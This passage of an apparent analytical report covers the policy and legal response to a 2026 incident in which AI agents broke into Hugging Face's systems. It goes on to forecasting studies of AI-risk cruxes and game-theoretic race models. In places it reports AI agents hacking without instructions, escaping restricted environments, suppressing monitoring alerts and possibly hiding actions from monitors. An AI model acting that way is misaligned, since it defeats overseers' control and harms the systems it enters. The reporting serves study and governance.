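Members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill on 23 July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By 11 September, senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.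 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October Trump named his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". On 5 November the Justice Department announced a related task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as protecting American AI technology and preventing its misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. That purpose fits the July attack poorly, because the agents broke in without anyone telling them to.

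On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No law requires them to meet either date.

Congress may do more in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and a bill that would expand incident reporting. But as of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

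States had more binding rules, but few of them were responses to the attack. On 6 July, before the attack, Illinois's governor signed a law covering the most advanced AI systems (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California already had such a law, but it didn't cover the attack. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California laws, which regulate the people who audit AI systems. Developers still don't have to commission an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside AI companies and requiring a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The state published broader recommendations for legislation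 on 18 November.

The response has also included lawsuits. A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September to bar it and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Bonta sued on 16 November, calling the company's testing a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

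The European Union had to decide whether its existing binding law, the AI Act, applied. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that it does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

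### Whether the response lowered the risk

The clearest gains are in OpenAI's own defences. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These repairs lower the risk from today's systems but do less about a future model that can find flaws its testers cannot.

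The response may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and Bonta cited this report against the company in November. But his complaint also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so a company that hid an incident could fare even worse if anyone found out. Mandatory reporting would reduce the incentive to stay silent, since a company could no longer avoid trouble by publishing less.

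### Updating on a voluntary response

A scenario writer can use the response to revise the probability that institutions answer serious AI incidents with binding rules. Suppose the writer starts at 50%. The rival hypothesis is that institutions mostly settle for voluntary measures. A response that is only voluntary has probability 0.3 if institutions tend to adopt binding rules and 0.8 under the rival hypothesis. All three numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

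0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27%

The best source for the 0.3 and the 0.8 would be a count of past disasters in many fields and the rules that followed each one. Discussions of warning shots tend to offer single cases instead. *What is a "warning shot"?* gives two, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Covid-19 pandemic, which exposed the need for better international coordination and investment in vaccines. People remember both because they were prominent, and a list of memorable disasters can't show how often disasters change the rules, since it leaves out the accidents that changed nothing.

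The 0.3 also has to be tied to a date. Legislatures are slow, so even a country that will eventually pass a strict law probably won't have done so after two months. For each of four dates, the table gives an invented probability that the response is still only voluntary, and the result of updating from 50%.

| Counting stops | If institutions tend to adopt binding rules | If they settle for voluntary measures | Updated probability of binding rules |
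|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 48% |
| Early December 2026 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| July 2027 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 38% |
| July 2028 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 27% |

The 27% is right if two years have passed without binding rules. Using the same 0.3 and 0.8 in December 2026 mistakes an unfinished response for a refusal. Five months without a law should lower the probability only to about 46%.

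The result depends even more on what counts as a binding response. If the writer counts California's September laws, and binding rules within five months have probability 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.05 under its rival, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 80%. The case for counting them is weak because they bind auditors, not developers, and bills signed in early September were almost certainly in the legislature before July. New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that does bind developers, but it concerns how chatbots behave with children. The lawsuits and the EU inquiries apply rules that existed before the attack, but a court order could still restrict OpenAI without new legislation, which suggests a separate category for enforcement.

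Counting one response several times is a different error. The accord, Clayton's appointment, the Justice Department's task force and the December deadlines are all voluntary or organisational steps by the same administration. Entering them as four independent observations, each with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, would cut the 50% to 2%. A scenario writer should enter everything that follows one incident as a single observation, and set the deadline and define "binding" before looking at the outcome.

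## Forecasters' disagreements as branching points

People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face attack partly because they already disagreed about how dangerous AI would become. The best events for splitting a scenario are those whose outcomes would change such views. Cottier and Shah's diagram listed cruxes but didn't measure how much each one mattered, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities without saying what would change them. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches forecasting, measured how much particular questions matter.

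### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI had 22 people who disagreed about AI argue with one another for eight weeks. The report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The eleven sceptics came from FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, where each had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because FRI recruited from opposite ends of the debate, the gap between the groups is little evidence of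 how widely opinion varies in general.

The forecasters all estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their narrow definition covered extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition also includes futures in which billions of people survive without power, so a modeller can't put a figure based on one definition into a network built on the other.

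Participants read background material, debated online and met an opponent by video every two weeks to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

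Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because in a final survey each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

### What an answer is worth

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, nearly all due by 2030, would change their estimates. FRI scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

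In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. An event with probability 0.2 would raise this forecast to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p) if p is the correct probability.

- Before the answer: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- After the answer: 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.042 + 0.038 = 0.08

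Learning whether the event happens therefore reduces the original error of 0.09 by an average of 0.01, or one ninth, while learning whether the catastrophe itself happens would remove all of it.

FRI used a logarithmic score instead, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If C is the event and U the catastrophe, the formula is:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

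D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D(p, q) is the improvement in score that a forecaster can expect from replacing q with p when p is right. With base-10 logarithms, the invented example gives 0.019. The maximum, for a question that reveals whether the catastrophe happens, is 0.141. The event's value is about 14% of that maximum, and FRI reports this percentage to compare people with very different starting estimates.

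The choice of score matters most for sceptics. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1% and sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise it to 1%. Learning whether the event happens would reduce this person's uncertainty on average by less than 0.1% as measured by squared error, but by nearly 2% as measured by the logarithmic score, which gives a tenfold increase a lot of weight even when both probabilities are small.

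### Questions that move one side

The table gives median answers for five of the questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so the two conditional risks need not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
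| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages 4% a year or more from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

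Among the questions due by 2030, the most valuable one for each group was whether people it trusts would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers scored 2.4% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and nothing for the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters scored 1.2% for sceptics and 0.4% for the concerned group. Participants probably valued these questions because a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust would suggest that something important had happened, not because they would copy their peers.

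Faster US growth had no value as a signal of danger for the median member of either group. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and danger, and 4% growth seemed unremarkable compared with past booms.

### Questions that bring two people together

A question can matter a great deal to one forecaster even if its answer is likely to widen a disagreement. One concerned participant, whom FRI calls Riley, put the risk at 30%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay near zero either way. Both thought a change of mind unlikely, so they should expect the answer to widen the gap between them from 30 percentage points to about 33.

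FRI's "value of discrimination" compares two people's present disagreement with the disagreement they can expect once a question is answered. The question about evaluators scored highest on this measure. FRI ranked all 121 possible pairs by how much that question was expected to reduce their disagreement, and Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned) were the middle pair.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
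| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined the two chances in the first row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On FRI's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 1.2 points, apparently by applying that percentage to the gap in points.

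The gap between the two closes only if evaluators find nothing, in which case Yael becomes less worried, and it widens if they find the abilities. This question was still the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs. Another fairly good question was whether the compute needed to match the best result on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month, a measure close to the software efficiency that growth models track. Answering it would reduce the median pair's disagreement by only about 1.4%.

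Two forecasters can expect to move closer by learning whether an event happens only if they disagree about how likely it is. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold if the event happened and if it didn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If two forecasters use the same weights, the weighted average of their future gaps can't be smaller than their present gap. In an extreme example invented by FRI, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

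### Better questions from interviews

The participants had to invent their own questions, and FRI suspected there were better ones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to find questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The result is a small Bayesian network with these events as its nodes.

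The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. For comparison, they did the same for ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms.

| Source | Question | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
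| Interviews | AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| Interviews | AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% |
| Interviews | Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| Interviews | Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible (by 2030) | 1.37% |
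| Platforms | A project to align superintelligent AI succeeds | 0.28% |
| Platforms | AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the sample was too small for statistical significance. The interviews also produced proportionally more questions about alignment and about concrete harm.

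The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions for interest rather than for how well they predict extinction. The scores also come from eight people who were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and many of their forecasts were very quick. The experts cared more about whether anyone would succeed in aligning advanced AI. A scenario writer with little time could use a small version of the method by asking a few people with different views which events would change their minds.

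The revenue question is closest to a growth model's output. A modeller could estimate revenue from simulated AI spending, though the two differ.

### Where to split the story

A scenario should branch at the event that has the most value of information for its readers. If the readers disagree, the writer should prefer an event to which they assign different probabilities but whose outcome they would interpret in the same way. The event also has to be settled early enough for them to act on its outcome.

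Explosive growth fails the second condition. The median estimate of the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among sceptics. The question had more value for the concerned group than any question due to resolve by 2030. But ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. One reason for the lower estimates was that a world that survived such growth would have shown it could control powerful AI. The arrow from growth to catastrophe in a risk network therefore has a disputed sign. A writer who branches on growth needs a second branch for whether people control the systems that cause it.

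The question about evaluators makes a better branching point. Blake and Yael gave it different probabilities, both would become more worried if evaluators found the abilities, and the answer is due in 2030. A writer could describe one scenario in which evaluators find the abilities and another in which years of progress pass without evaluators finding them.

But each story still contains the original disagreement, because Blake would put the risk near 0.2% in both and Yael at 19% or more. The concerned group was also divided about what a finding would mean. Some expected shorter timelines and more danger, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. So the first story should split again on whether developers contain the system after the finding, because a single "yes" branch would average these two readings together.

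The value of information also gives little weight to events that are shocking but unlikely. The median sceptic gave only a 0.25% chance to two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030, but would put the risk at 1.3% if they happened, more than ten times the usual figure. An emergency planner may still want to use that scenario to test preparedness.

Branches from these studies show what an event is evidence of, which may differ from what it causes. Most participants seem to have estimated the risk in a world where the event had happened, including whatever else that would imply. A writer comparing policies therefore can't infer the effect of a new law from their answers.

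### Cruxes after the events of 2026

None of the adversarial collaboration's questions had a 2025 or 2026 deadline. All except the one on growth were due by 2030, and the earliest conditional-trees questions are due in 2030. Events in 2026 are still relevant to some of these questions, because a question can be answered yes before its deadline.

One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power. The concerned group's median probability was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking without instructions and getting round attempts to curtail the system, so the July attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify. It is less clear whether OpenAI's response counts as trying to disable or destroy the system, because the company paused training and then resumed, which looks more like repair. A lenient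 judge might already answer yes, but a strict one would probably leave the question open.

Another question was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. Even a confirmed solution would matter little here, because the question had no value for the median sceptic, and the median concerned participant's risk estimate would be 20% with a solution and 24% without one.

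The attack doesn't settle the evaluators' question either. To settle it, they would have to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory, and breaking into another company's systems is only part of this.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Risk networks depend on experts' estimates, and the checks so far suggest that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports a September 2025 follow-up in which superforecasters were found to have given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that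 then occurred.

FRI also runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median answer was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median date if they do. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but FRI concluded in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A modeller who takes arrival dates from such experts should probably allow for earlier dates.

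It is much less clear whether the same experts underestimate the risk of catastrophe. As a hypothetical example, suppose a modeller gives equal weight to the two groups' final estimates, 0.12% and 20%, for an average of 10.1%. If the early arrival of gold medals is twice as likely under the concerned group's overall view of AI as under the other group's, the concerned group's weight rises to two-thirds and the average to 13.4%. If skill at forecasting mathematics contests is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe, 1.1 times as likely might be a fairer figure, and the average rises only to 10.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in a group's risk estimates for 2100.

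There is also little evidence that people can forecast how they would change their minds. After about ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if the disasters happened. After about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%. Some concerned participants also said that new policies would barely change their views, while others lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news.

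### Worldviews that near-term questions don't reach

The strongest doubt about branching at cruxes is that the two groups disagree about something deeper than AI. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The groups also differed over whether catastrophe or survival needs many things to happen together, as do Carlsmith's and Soares's arguments. If these habits of thought determine the estimates, no question about 2030 will settle much of the disagreement, and the 5% reduction for the middle pair is to be expected.

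The effect is small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, so small expected changes are compatible with an open mind. Individuals' own best questions also did better than the group figures suggest, capturing 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

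The study also asked about events one at a time. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% sees three surprising events, each ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If the events are independent within each kind of world, the odds rise a thousandfold and the estimate becomes about 50%. Real surprises would be related, because an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to write its own successors, so the estimate would rise by a smaller amount that nobody has measured.

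A third reply is that much of the dispute concerns timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The study also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The table gives the median probability that at least one of them first happens in each period.

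| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the thousand years the groups nearly agree, though forecasts that long deserve very little trust. When FRI asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the groups' medians were 2045 and 2450.

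Timing doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since the groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A writer can model the two views as separate networks with their own probabilities and run the same events through both. The sceptics' reasons for expecting a long delay also suggest a later branching point. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide against using powerful AI. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed was 20%, against 4% for the concerned group. A scenario that branches here can describe, year by year, what companies and governments do with a finished system.

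## Race models and investment in safety

What a company does with a finished AI system depends partly on how close its rivals are to finishing theirs. Race models are game-theoretic or evolutionary models in which competing developers choose how much speed to give up for safety. They are used to calculate the effect of rivals, which growth models mostly leave out and risk networks tend to represent with a subjective estimate.

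### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

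A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5 (invented numbers). The weaker team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's.

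| Leader's safety | Laggard must go below | Laggard's payoff if it undercuts | Laggard's payoff if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the laggard would win with a safety level just below 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to just over 70%. A leader that unilaterally raises its safety level can therefore make disaster more likely.

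In general, the laggard is indifferent when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, where Δ is the leader's lead in capability. This gives the leader's safety level as a function of its lead:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses s = µ / (en).
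- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1).

Under complete ignorance, lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the formula s = µ / (en), where s again can't exceed 1.

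The table gives the chance of disaster in five cases, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the risk. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

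Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

Racing lowers every team's expected payoff. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives this payoff for each team. In the first row of the table, with all capabilities known, it is 0.17, compared with 0.5 if both teams chose total safety. The paper's proposed remedy is a windfall clause, a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits. If the winner in the two-team example gives the loser a tenth of the prize, and the teams care only about money, the same reasoning as before shows that the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

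### When cheaper safety fails

Robert Trager and four co-authors studied what happens when research makes safety easier to achieve. In their model, developers choose a point on a curve that gives the highest performance available at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version, explains that a safety breakthrough makes systems of the same performance safer, but that developers may respond by building more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals. This response is called risk compensation, and a familiar example is drivers who speed up because they wear seat belts.

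A small model with invented numbers shows how the second effect can cancel the first. Each of two developers chooses a performance level p, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner avoids a disaster with probability exp(−kp), where k is the danger per unit of performance, and receives a prize only if it does. In equilibrium, each developer chooses p = 1/(2k), so the risk of disaster is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%, for any k. The table adds a limit of 4 on performance.

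| Danger per unit, k | Performance each developer chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 39% |
| 0.0625 | 4 (the limit) | 22% |

The first halving of k would have cut the risk to 22% if developers had kept performance at 2, but they doubled performance instead. The second halving does reduce the risk, because developers can't raise performance any further. In the web app, too, small safety improvements can have no effect until developers reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, since they are probably already at the boundary. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

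*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state far behind has little to gain by cutting corners, but one that is fairly close and strongly hostile may gamble. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. In Armstrong's formula, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety. In both models, greater enmity never lowers the risk.

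Compute enters directly in a model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponent θ is the strength of the trade-off, or how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1 when θ is 2 and rise to about 10.7 to 1 when θ is 0.5.

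Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. A growth model projects the fall in the price of compute, but someone would still have to measure θ to know whether that fall makes the race safer. They also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can't compete and it can spend freely on safety. A modest subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to the developer that worries more about safety, because the rival spends less on safety to keep up. They tested these results numerically at many settings but did not prove them. The result about large subsidies also assumes that a more powerful system doesn't win a bigger prize.

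### Developers who copy success

The Anh Han and colleagues assumed that developers copy whatever seems to work, as successful traits spread in evolutionary biology, rather than reasoning their way to a Nash equilibrium. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need W rounds of progress to win a race. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a fixed market benefit during the race in proportion to their speed, but a developer earns nothing from the market if the public finds out it is unsafe.

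This simplification ignores costs and income during the race, so only the final prize counts. In this invented example, an unsafe developer moves at speed 1.5 and has a 50% chance of disaster, and the prize is worth 1 per round at normal speed. The table gives a developer's average payoff per round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

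Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but an unsafe developer beats a safe one. If half the developers are safe, the safe ones get an average payoff of 0.25 and the unsafe ones about 0.56.

In the usual update rule for such models, a developer compares itself with another chosen at random and copies the other's strategy with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

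In this formula, β is the strength of imitation. When β is 4, a safe developer that meets an unsafe one becomes unsafe with probability 78%, and an unsafe developer that meets a safe one becomes safe with probability 22%. Unsafe development therefore spreads, although it leaves everyone worse off.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, r, and the speed of unsafe developers, v. If only the prize counts, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when r is above 1 − 1/v. Safe development spreads from an even split of safe and unsafe developers when r is above 1 − 1/(3v). When v is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

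| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for developers as a group | Strategy that spreads | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can slow useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Can help |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Not needed |

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes the same three regions and concludes that only the middle one requires regulation. Suppose a regulator fines unsafe developers 0.7 a round. Safe development then spreads whether r is 50% or 20%, but each developer's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.50 when r is 50% and falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when r is 20%. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing only developers that break a voluntary commitment to safety avoids this over-regulation and still greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle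 region.

The word "better" rests on the strong assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) defends a version of this assumption for races in particular applications, where the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. The assumption doesn't fit a loss of control over AI. In the example with r at 20%, unsafe development gains each developer only 0.10 a round, so what looks like over-regulation would be sensible if the harm to outsiders were greater than that.

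### Reputation and experiments

Later models change who the players are and what they know. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds users, who decide whether to adopt a product, and news coverage, which can damage an unsafe developer's reputation. In this model, coverage can make safe development spread without government rules, unless the reporting is unreliable or it costs too much to follow the news or make products safe.

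*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race, to test whether they respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. This supports the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks, though players in an experiment lose far less in a disaster than a company would.

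*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends such a game to more than two companies and uses language models as players. A safe choice advances a company by 1.0 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race has a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. A company's risk of losing everything depends on how many unsafe choices it has made. Language models chose more extreme strategies than people, so they are poor substitutes for human decision-makers in a wargame about AI companies.

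### From a growth model to a risk network and back

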